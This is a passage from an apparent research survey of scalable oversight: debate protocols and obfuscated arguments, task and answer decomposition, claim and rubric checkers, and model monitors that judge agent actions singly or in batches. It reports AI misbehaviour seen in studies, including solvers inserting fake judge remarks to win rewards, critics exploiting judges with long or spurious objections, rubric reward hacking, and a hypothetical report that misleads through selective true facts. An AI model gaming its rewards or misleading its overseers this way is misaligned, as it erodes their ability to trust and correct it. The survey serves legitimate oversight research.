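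Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain why nobody can find the error. But they built obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and these looked much like honest arguments. To build one, the debater finds a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both statements in the same way. In a version that uses formal logic, exactly one statement is false after every split. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 statements, so a judge who checks one at random has a 99.9% chance of picking a true one.

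The judge can't reject every long argument in which the opponent alleges a flaw but can't locate it, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. Verdicts were still hard to reach when the units were small. In two partly expanded honest arguments, each with around 30 claims, the largest disagreement on a final claim was between about 100% and 96% confidence. To favour the honest side, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

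They concluded that debate may be trustworthy only when an argument is small enough for a debater to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it contains many. Researchers have since developed protocols for both cases.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate relies on arguments being small enough to search. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) objects that the original debate scheme could require an honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Its protocol lets an honest debater win with a feasible amount of computation, but the debaters must write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge.

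This blocks the RSA-2048 trick. To show that there is no factor below X, the dishonest debater would have to write out a check of every candidate, which would take far too long. If a debater does write out a false argument in full, the opponent can read it with comparable effort, find the bad step and show it to the judge, so the judge still evaluates a single step.

For the pull request, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Writing all this may be impossible even when the coder's own reasoning was short. A model may reach its answer through concepts that people don't have, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an explanation a person could judge can then be too long for the model to produce. Splitting the argument recursively avoids writing it all out but brings back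 the obfuscation problem.

### Putting probabilities on the sub-claims

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but no longer requires the challenger to find the flaw. The prover splits a claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen sub-claim until they reach one small enough for the judge, whose ruling shows how far off the last probability was.

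The prover also earns or loses points along the way, depending on whether the estimator is consistent. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 90% chance of being true, but after the prover splits the claim, the estimator's probabilities for the parts imply only a 40% chance. The prover gains points in proportion to the 50-point gap if it had said 90% was too high, and loses the same amount if it had said 90% was too low. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest prover still gains overall even if it exposes the estimator's inconsistency late.

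An obfuscated argument now gains the prover very little. If one of ten sub-claims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover has to choose one and will most likely choose a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that sub-claim in the same way, the next error is at most about one point. When neither side can locate the flaw, the prover cannot show that the estimates are wrong.

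The drawback is that the estimator can defeat some true arguments by doubting many of their parts slightly. To win, an honest prover needs an argument that is stable. Suppose each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if the chance that its conclusion changes is then at most

ρ × ε

however the errors on different sub-claims are correlated. When every one of 50 steps must be right, ρ is 50. With a 1% chance of error on each step, the errors could be spread so that one step is wrong half the time and the conclusion fails half the time. Long proofs are therefore unstable, as are procedures such as the refund desk's, where one skipped check makes the payment improper.

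An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities (the chance that one sub-claim is true given the others). The July 2026 version uses the separate probability of each sub-claim, as above. The corrected theorem requires stability only so that honest provers can win. A dishonest prover gains little even from an unstable argument, but the protocol rejects some true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their protocol can't avoid this because it can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable.

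The guarantee also covers only the average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side on a particular one. The estimator may need a great deal of computation, because the theorem's bound contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. That factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

### Choosing the sub-claim at random

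*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) achieves a stronger guarantee with simpler rules. One debater, the proposer, splits a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If the other, the challenger, shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few sub-claims, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a sub-claim at random and the debate continues on that. The judge rules on the final sub-claim. The challenger has to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't need to know which part is false.

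In Li and colleagues' example, a conclusion holds if a majority of published papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the proposer claims that 66 of them meet both conditions. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so the proposer is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random therefore exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 17/66, or just over a quarter.

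For other kinds of argument, the challenger gives each sub-claim a weight and picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights. Any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and the challenger makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That smallest sum is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, which is the same quantity as ρ in prover-estimator debate. With 66 papers claimed, each gets a weight of 1/17 and the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues round the proportions to 2/3 and 1/2, which gives exactly 4.

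If the debate goes through *d* rounds of splitting and ρ is at most 4 in each, a single run exposes a false claim with probability at least

(1/4)ᵈ

Suppose the claim about each paper rests on 99 pieces of evidence in the same way, and each of those on 99 more. Each three-round run then has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the false claim. About 190 runs give a 95% chance of exposing it, and each run needs one verdict from the judge. An exhaustive check would need 99³ verdicts, or 970,299.

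If a proposer claims only 50 of the 99 papers, one mistake would overturn the majority, so every paper gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. Under a limit of 4, the proposer loses immediately, even if the claim is true. Raising the limit to 50 would allow the claim, but a run with three such rounds might succeed only once in 125,000 attempts, and a 95% chance of at least one success would take about 374,000 runs. The proposer could instead look for a sturdier argument for the same conclusion.

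Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol has a guarantee that holds for each individual question. An honest proposer with a suitable argument always wins, and a false claim loses with at least the probability given by the formula, whatever the proposer does.

These guarantees treat the judge's verdicts on final sub-claims as correct by definition. Real judges make mistakes, and repeated runs give them more chances to do so. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of sound sub-claims, independently on each run. If one loss in 190 runs is enough to reject a claim, that rule will reject 85% of true claims. Counting the losses would work better, since a true claim would lose 1% of runs and a false one at least 2.5%, if the judge caught every false sub-claim. But telling those two rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way would take roughly 750 runs.

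Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If ρ is at least 4 in each of three rounds, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 answers from human judgment. In general, the minimum for an error rate of ε is

(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

This holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and an honest challenger helps, and it counts the challenger's questions as well as the judge's. The proof assumes that every final sub-claim is a different question. It also treats human judgment as a black box, so debaters can learn what a person would say about a question only by asking. In other settings, verifiers do much better when they can use the inner structure of what they check. Li and colleagues doubt that those methods would carry over to people, since nobody can read the code behind human judgment, but they leave open whether some weaker assumption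 would help.

### Training with verdicts on the whole answer

Experiments with language models mostly test the other form of debate, where the judge rules on the answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that, in early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate more broadly and found that, without hidden text, it did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly. In later tests without hidden information, Elasky and colleagues had the judge mark each debater correct or incorrect, with a confidence from 50% to 100%. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from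 wrong ones.

Those studies used debate to judge answers from already-trained models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to supply the reward during training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from a model's verdicts. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as the critic, and the judge read one critique before ruling. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

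| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, which is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic. With the judge alone, accuracy fell as the solver learned to win without being right. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or a critic. A developer without an answer key would not know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

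The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured wordy arguments. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. This kept the contest balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They think debate training without such limits probably teaches the critic to exploit the judge by default. Kenton's team reports that in similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

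When the judge could not reason before answering, it was easily swayed, and critics invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis. Letting the solver reply to the critique made this judge's verdicts more stable and raised the solver's accuracy. The reply brought no benefit with a stronger judge.

The choice of unit may have held debate back here. The judge had to rule on the final answer, not on the reasoning. A critic can show that one step is wrong without showing that the answer is wrong, so the judge may still have to solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is much harder than confirming a single error, and that it removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. When the judge had no critic, making the solver write its solutions in short numbered steps didn't help. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly.

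### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges on 100 pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, with three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose the statement they believed before reading the debate and again afterwards. The human experiments involved 507 people. By design, about half of the judges in each condition started with a false belief about the broader topic. In some tests with models, the researchers wrote a true or false belief into the model's instructions.

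| Judge | Starting beliefs | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Their own, about half false | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | None supplied | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None supplied | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | None supplied | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Supplied, half false | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | Supplied, half false | 53.8% | 60.9% |
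| Claude Sonnet 4 | Supplied, half false | 52.3% | 50.8% |

The improvement for people was statistically significant, but their accuracy was still only slightly above chance. When a single adviser argued for one statement, people's accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several people's verdicts and weighting them by confidence gave the best result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another afterwards brought no further improvement.

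The paper's title overstates the contrast between people and models. The changes in both Claude Sonnet 4 rows could be due to chance, but GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o all improved significantly. Models without supplied beliefs started with far higher accuracy than people, which left less room to improve. Models with supplied beliefs are a closer match to people, although a belief written into a prompt may not behave like one that a person holds. The choice of judge does matter a great deal, since the same kind of debate helped some models but reduced Gemma-3-4B's accuracy to near chance on questions it had mostly answered correctly.

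Confidence was a useful guide to which human verdicts to trust. Among people who judged alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right after the debate. Of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75.0% were right, but only 27.6% were that confident.

### Tests of the single-sub-claim form

Searches found no experiments in which language models narrow a debate to one sub-claim and a judge rules on that alone. In their July 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still list training language models with their protocol as an open question, and Li and colleagues report only proofs. The closest test is by Barnes and Christiano, who used human debaters and discovered the problem of obfuscated arguments in the process.

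In a small 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The experiment limited what the judge could see but did not narrow the unit of judgment, since the classifier still had to name the digit in the whole image.

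Nobody yet knows whether a model judge is more accurate on the final sub-claim than on the answer, or how often real questions have arguments stable enough for the newer protocols. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect their protocol to suit scientific conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence better than mathematical proofs, which they suggest checking by computer. To compare the two units directly, researchers could run each recursive debate once and show the same record to two groups of judges, one ruling on the answer and the other on the final sub-claim. The test would need both sound and false answers, with some of the false ones resting on obfuscated arguments.

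## Splitting a task or an answer into parts judged separately

In recursive debate, the judge examines only the part of an argument that the debate has narrowed to. An overseer can instead cover every part and combine the verdicts. The overseer can split the task before the work starts, so that separate calls to a model each do a small piece, or have a model do the whole task and then split the finished answer into claims or criteria. Splitting the task can add errors to the answer because it limits what the model sees while it works, whereas splitting a finished answer affects only the verdict, unless the developer then trains on that verdict.

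### Training on questions split into easier ones

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks too large for a person to do or judge. A person breaks a question into useful sub-questions, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The person never judges a hard answer as a whole. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. In the next round its copies can handle harder sub-questions, so together they and the person can answer harder questions.

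Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model sees a rule that sends each of 64 numbers to another, and must find where a number ends up after the rule is applied up to 64 times. A question about 64 applications splits into two questions about 32. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split and combine questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

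These tests used a short program in place of a person, so they give no evidence on whether people can split real tasks well. The trained model may also solve a problem in a completely different way from the splits it learned from, so an overseer who approved every split would not have checked how the model works.

### Judging book summaries without reading the book

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a similar approach with human overseers. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. People compared pairs of summaries, judging each only against the text the model had summarised, and training favoured the kind they preferred. Above the lowest level, that text consisted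 of other summaries.

Reading a whole book took a person more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took over an hour more. Together, that is over 50 times as long as one of the split tasks took.

Wu and colleagues tested the summaries on 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book and rated the summaries on a seven-point scale. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but the average was well below that of human-written summaries.

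Summaries of whole books also got lower ratings than summaries at any single level, because errors accumulated from one level to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A person judging the next level would see a proposal in the input and, under the task's rules, would be right to approve a summary that repeated it.

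Omissions build up in the same way. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency. The final summary can miss resentment growing slowly between two characters if each sign of it is too minor to include in the summary of its passage. The verdicts also became less reliable, since people agreed less with one another when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

Wu and colleagues suggest letting people consult the original text when the input looks confusing or contradictory. They would then see more context while judging the same unit, but would lose some of the time saved. GPT-3 could read only about 2,000 tokens at once, so the model needed the split as much as the overseers did. Current models can read a whole book, which removes one source of these errors, but a person checking the summary against the book still has just as much to read.

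### A million steps with a vote on each

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task as finely as possible with a system called MAKER. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 (1,048,575) moves, so a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong has almost no chance of finishing.

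MAKER made separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose each sample is right with probability *p* and, in the worst case, all the wrong samples agree. With a required lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

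1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

For short replies, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates of around one in a thousand. At exactly that rate, a lead of three gives about a one-in-a-billion chance of a wrong move and a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle. A lead of two would give only a 35% chance of completing it. The actual run finished without an error.

The run took at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. In theory the required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need slightly more votes per step. Giving each call more moves would cost far more, because votes count only if whole sequences of moves match. With the same error rate and lead, the formula implies that 10,000 moves per call would multiply the cost by about 22,000.

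Voting works only if the samples rarely make the same mistake. In two separate runs on 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong in both runs. But long or badly formatted replies tended to share mistakes, so MAKER discarded them and sampled again instead of repairing them. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The prompt supplied a correct strategy, so the model never had to plan. The steps were all alike, and the position of the disks contained all the information required for the next call. Each step had one right answer, so the system could count votes by exact match, and the researchers could measure the error rate before the full run.

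A refund desk offers few of these advantages. Two good replies to a customer rarely match word for word, and whether a payment is proper depends on what the agent did earlier. A vote also measures agreement rather than correctness, so if the strategy in every prompt had been wrong, the calls would have produced the same wrong moves.

### Scoring a finished answer claim by claim

FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) established the usual way of splitting a finished text into factual claims. *FactAlign* (2024) describes a checker modelled on both. The checker splits each sentence into short claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, searches for evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The text's score is typically the share of its claims that are supported. A model does all of this, which avoids the estimated $4 cost of having people check one text.

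The score depends on how finely the checker splits the answer. Suppose only the date is wrong in the sentence "The customer bought the kettle in Leeds on 3 May and returned it unopened". A checker that treats the sentence as one claim scores it 0 out of 1, while a checker that splits it into five claims (the purchase, the place, the date, the return and the kettle being unopened) scores it 4 out of 5.

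| Claims in the sentence | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| The purchase; the return | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| The item; the place; the date; the unopened return | 3 of 4 | 75% |

A model can raise its score by adding easy facts, without correcting any errors. Adding four to the finest split would raise the score from 75% to 88%. Scores are therefore comparable only when the same checker has split both texts, and preferably when the texts are of similar length.

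Claims can also lose their meaning when the checker removes them from their context. Rewriting "returned it unopened" to name the customer and the kettle is easy, but keeping everything that qualifies a claim is harder. If the text reads "The customer says the kettle was unopened", a checker that drops the first three words turns a true statement into one that may be false.

Sometimes the missing context is too spread out to restore with a short quotation. In an experiment by the research organisation Ought (2020), judges saw short quotations from a film review that described a group of activists as "rich kids" and "brats". The quotations seemed to support the claim that the activists were at high school. It was clear from the full review that they were immature adults, but no quotation short enough to use as a rebuttal showed this.

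### Scoring a finished answer against a rubric

Checking each claim in an answer shows whether the answer is true but not whether it is useful, since a short answer that states only obvious facts can score 100%. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain or avoid, and the overseer judges each item. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark, physicians wrote a rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations.

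Developers also use rubrics to train models. The reward is the total weight of the items the answer satisfies, divided by the weight of all the items. If a rubric gives a weight of 5 to telling a patient to seek emergency care, 3 to asking about medication and 2 to explaining the cause, an answer that does everything except ask about medication gets a reward of 0.7.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (gpt-oss-120B) to score its answers against rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of rubric items newly credited by the judge that three frontier models all rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge,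 it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

In 36% of the wrongly credited items, the answer met only part of the item. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29%, it accepted something only loosely related. Splitting compound items into smaller ones might prevent some errors of the first kind, but it would prevent few of the others.

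A better judge also can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. The three frontier models compared medical answers from the original model with those from the model trained with the stronger judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

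The rubrics' weighting may explain this result. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on whether the content was correct or on what the answer avoided. The judges read the full answer in both comparisons, so the difference came from what they were asked to decide, not from how much they saw. The judges without rubrics could also be wrong, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once. Still, the result is a clear reason not to use item scores as the only measure of quality.

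Other forms of gaming exploit the judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length, and introduces a test environment in which researchers plant known biases in the judge.

A developer can watch for all of these by adding a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger model from another family regrade answers every 20 training steps, then counts the items that only the training judge accepts. The second judge matters because the training score may never show when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the training score was still at or near its highest when training ended, although the scores given by frontier models had peaked midway.

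### When every part passes and the whole is wrong

Suppose a model writes this report for the manager of the refund desk:

- The desk introduced the refund agent on 1 March.
- The desk received 40 complaints in February.
- It received 20 complaints in March.
- Customers rated the agent's replies 4.6 out of 5.

Every statement in the report matches the records, so a claim checker scores it 100%. It also gets full marks on a rubric that covers the launch date, the complaints before and after, and the customer rating. The manager concludes that the agent has halved complaints and stops reviewing its refunds.

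But the desk handled 2,000 requests in February and only 1,000 in March, so customers complained about 2% of requests in both months. The report omits the number of requests. It never states that the agent reduced complaints, so a checker would find no false claim. The manager inferred this from the selection and order of true statements.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested checkers on this kind of fault. They rearranged the events in 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes to suggest false causes. In one example, a man is violent towards his partner, who later leaves him and goes out with someone else. The rearranged version makes it seem that her going out with someone else provoked the violence.

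They measured how often a checker scored an accurate text above a misleading one, where 50% is chance. FActScore, which splits the text into parts, reached 50.5% using GPT-4o-mini. The same model reached 64.2% when it judged each text as a whole. Splitting the text therefore removed nearly all of the model's ability to detect the fault, though even 64.2% is low and newer models may well do better.

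### Adding a verdict on how the parts combine

One reply to this problem is to keep the separate verdicts and add another on how the parts fit together. Zheng and colleagues built a checker called DoveScore that does this for the order of events. It sorts claims into events and descriptions, checks each one, and compares the order of the events in the text with their order in the source. It then multiplies the score for events by a score for their order. If eight of ten claims are events, every claim is true and the order scores 0.6, the total is

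0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68

whereas FActScore would give 1. DoveScore reached 65.3% on the misleading summaries, which is far better than FActScore but only one point above the verdict on the whole text. It would also give the manager's report full marks, because the events there are in the right order.

A broader question, such as whether the conclusion follows from the parts, could catch more kinds of fault. Some judges in Ought's experiment considered that question. An expert read a film review, made a true or false claim about it, and supported the claim with sub-claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against the claim. Some judges decided whether the quotations supported one sub-claim. Others saw the main claim and its sub-claims, and judged how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. The main claim passed only if every step passed.

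Ought chose the most favourable settings after seeing the results. With those settings, this method rejected 24 of 25 false claims but also 14 of 24 true ones, giving a J of 0.38 and an accuracy of 69%. Individual judges disagreed so much that other settings lowered accuracy to as little as 55%. With one looser setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those the judges had overlooked missing evidence.

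One false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach a global audience despite a ban in China. Its sub-claims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges were given the right step to examine and still missed that the sub-claims did not establish the claim.

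Like any extra check, a verdict on the combination adds false alarms. It also takes a lot of effort, because the overseer has to read all the parts. For a short answer, that is about as much work as judging the whole. Checking relations between pairs quickly becomes impractical, because 10 claims form 45 pairs and 100 claims form 4,950. DoveScore avoids this by ordering all the events in one pass, which may make it less accurate. To notice an omission, the overseer must look beyond the answer, as the manager would have to do to find the number of requests in February.

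### Accepting a claim after a few random checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a protocol that limits the risk of accepting a false claim even though a person checks only some of its parts. The main example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Two sessions can each look fine alone but have the same speaker at the same time, a conflict that shows only when the sessions are compared. Before questioning the model, the organiser therefore lists every requirement the schedule must meet, including one for each pair of sessions that share a speaker or room.

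In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. A single failure leads to rejection. Each pass multiplies an evidence score, which starts at 1, by

1 / (1 − *r* × *d*)

Here *r* is the lowest probability that the organiser carries out the check correctly, and *d* is the lowest probability that a correct check exposes a false claim. The organiser accepts when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of accepting a false claim, and rejects if the rounds run out first. If *r* and *d* are correct, the probability of accepting a false claim stays below δ however the model answers.

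A few checks are enough only if each one has a good chance of exposing any fault. If a schedule breaks just one of its 100 requirements, a random check lands on that requirement 1% of the time. With *r* at 0.9 and δ at 0.05, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks, and would miss the conflict 1% of the time if the organiser's mistakes were independent. Every extra round also gives a sound schedule another chance to fail because the organiser or the model makes a mistake.

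Matrix multiplication suits the protocol much better. To test whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, a person can choose a random column of zeros and ones, *x*, and check whether *A* times *Bx* equals *Cx*. If *C* contains any error, the two results differ at least half the time. Under the paper's assumptions about human reliability, five such tests accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91.1% of the time. Multiplying the matrices in full would be exact without human error, but at the assumed error rate it has a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong product, above the 5% target.

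That advantage depends on the paper's assumptions. If full multiplication is half as mentally demanding as assumed, its risk falls to 3.4% and it also meets both targets. Nobody has yet tested the protocol with people.

The guarantee also disappears if the overseer asks whatever questions seem useful. In simulations of this approach, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a stronger model about its answers. On graduate-level science questions, it accepted 66.9% of initially right answers and 14.9% of initially wrong ones unchanged, for a J of 0.52. On Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25.0% of right answers and 32.1% of wrong ones, for a J of −0.07.

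A schedule has a finite set of requirements, but for the manager's report, nobody can list every fact whose omission might mislead the manager. Random checks of the report's four statements would all pass, so someone with access to the desk's records still has to judge the report as a whole.

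## Checking an agent's work with a model: one action, a batch or the finished run

A misleading report does harm only if someone acts on it, but an agent's mistake can immediately send money or delete records. When a check happens therefore matters as much as how much it covers. An overseer can stop an action by checking it beforehand, but must then judge it without knowing what it will return. Waiting until the run is finished lets the overseer see every result, though it may then be too late to undo the harm. The overseers in the studies below are all models, and they check everything. Human approval and selective checking raise further problems.

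### Plans that differ in one action

Han and colleagues made the most direct comparison of batch sizes. They studied ordinary mistakes in customer service for an online shop and in tasks that span several apps. In each test, the overseer approved or rejected planned actions before the agent carried them out.

Each test used a sound plan and a copy with one faulty action. The faulty action replaced one that changes a database record, such as exchanging an item. In half of the faulty plans, the action had a wrong detail, such as a variant of the item that the customer had not requested. In 30%, the action was a change that nobody had asked for, and in 20%, it changed another customer's record. The shop's software would have accepted all these actions.

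The action that differed always came last in the batch. The researchers lengthened the batch by moving its starting point back, so more of the earlier actions counted as planned instead of completed. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a blue bottle for a red one. The agent looks up the customer, the order and the available bottles, then requests the exchange. If the overseer judges the exchange alone, the three lookups have already run, and their results show which product number belongs to the red bottle. If it judges all four actions as a batch, nothing has run yet, so it sees a product number but can't tell which bottle the number belongs to.

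### Longer batches mostly add false alarms

Six models judged batches of one, two, three, five and eight actions. The table shows the retail results for Llama-3.3-70B, the study's main overseer, and Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate of the six.

| Actions per verdict | Llama: catch rate | Llama: false alarms | Llama: J | Opus: catch rate | Opus: false alarms | Opus: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
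| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.346 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 0.953 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.602 | 100% | 19.4% | 0.806 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.347 | 100% | 32.3% | 0.677 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.108 | 100% | 74.2% | 0.258 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.035 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Both overseers had their highest catch rate with batches of eight, but they also rejected nearly every sound plan, which a team measuring only the catch rate would miss. The other four models did no better at that length, with J between −0.01 and 0. J fell less in the app tasks. From one action to eight, it dropped from 0.501 to 0.185 for Llama and from 0.658 to 0.289 for Opus. All six models did best with one or two actions in both settings.

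Switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's J for single retail actions from 0.516 to 0.725, but it did not help with batches of eight, where J was about 0.03 with or without it.

A more lenient threshold would help in some cases. Han and colleagues also asked the models for the probability that something was wrong, and found the threshold that gave the highest J at each batch length. In retail, Llama's J still fell from 0.596 for two actions to 0.205 for eight. In the app tasks it fell only from 0.384 to 0.348, so the overseer there seems mainly to have become stricter as batches grew. Checking single actions still gave a higher J, at 0.526.

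### The results that a batch withholds

Llama's stated reasons for rejecting sound retail plans changed with the number of actions in the batch. For one or two actions, 74% of these rejections claimed that a detail was wrong, often when it was right. For five or eight actions, 59% cited missing or insufficient evidence. In one exchange, Llama rejected the two-action batch by claiming that the item was not in the request, although it was. It rejected the five-action batch because it had not yet seen the order.

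To test whether missing results caused the decline, Han and colleagues gave Llama the results that all but the last action in the batch would have returned. For eight retail actions, the false-alarm rate fell from 93.5% to 29.0%, and J rose from 0.035 to 0.490. The catch rate also fell, from 97.0% to 78.0%, which suggests that many of the earlier catches came from rejecting almost everything. In the app tasks, J rose only from 0.185 to 0.349. Tools there often return nothing, so there were fewer results to add.

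The instructions made some of the false alarms unavoidable. They required the overseer to trace every important ID in a database change to a result that a tool had already returned, and to stop the plan at any action that depended on an earlier one in the same batch. An overseer that obeyed would have to reject the bottle exchange, though sound, when it came in a batch of four. The researchers also checked 12 sound eight-action batches in which the earlier actions did not depend on missing IDs. Llama still rejected 11, but this check left out the IDs in the final action, which changes the database.

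The decline therefore seems to come more from how little the overseer can verify in a batch than from how much text it has to read. Prompts for longer batches were shorter in this study, because they contained fewer results. Adding meaningless text to the eight-action prompts did not reduce the false alarms.

A real overseer can't see the results of actions that haven't run, so the researchers had another model predict them. With predicted results, Llama's J for eight retail actions was 0.082, the same as with filler text of equal length. For five actions, the predictions raised J from 0.108 to 0.299, while J was 0.450 with the real results. The predictions became less accurate the further ahead they went.

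Training worked better, but only at the batch lengths it covered. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on batches of one and two actions had a J of 0.620 for single actions and 0.040 for batches of eight. When the training included every length, J was 0.690 for single actions and 0.625 for batches of eight, on tasks the model had not seen. But the same procedure produced the planted errors in both training and testing, so the model may have learned to recognise that kind of error without needing the missing results, and real mistakes might be harder to detect.

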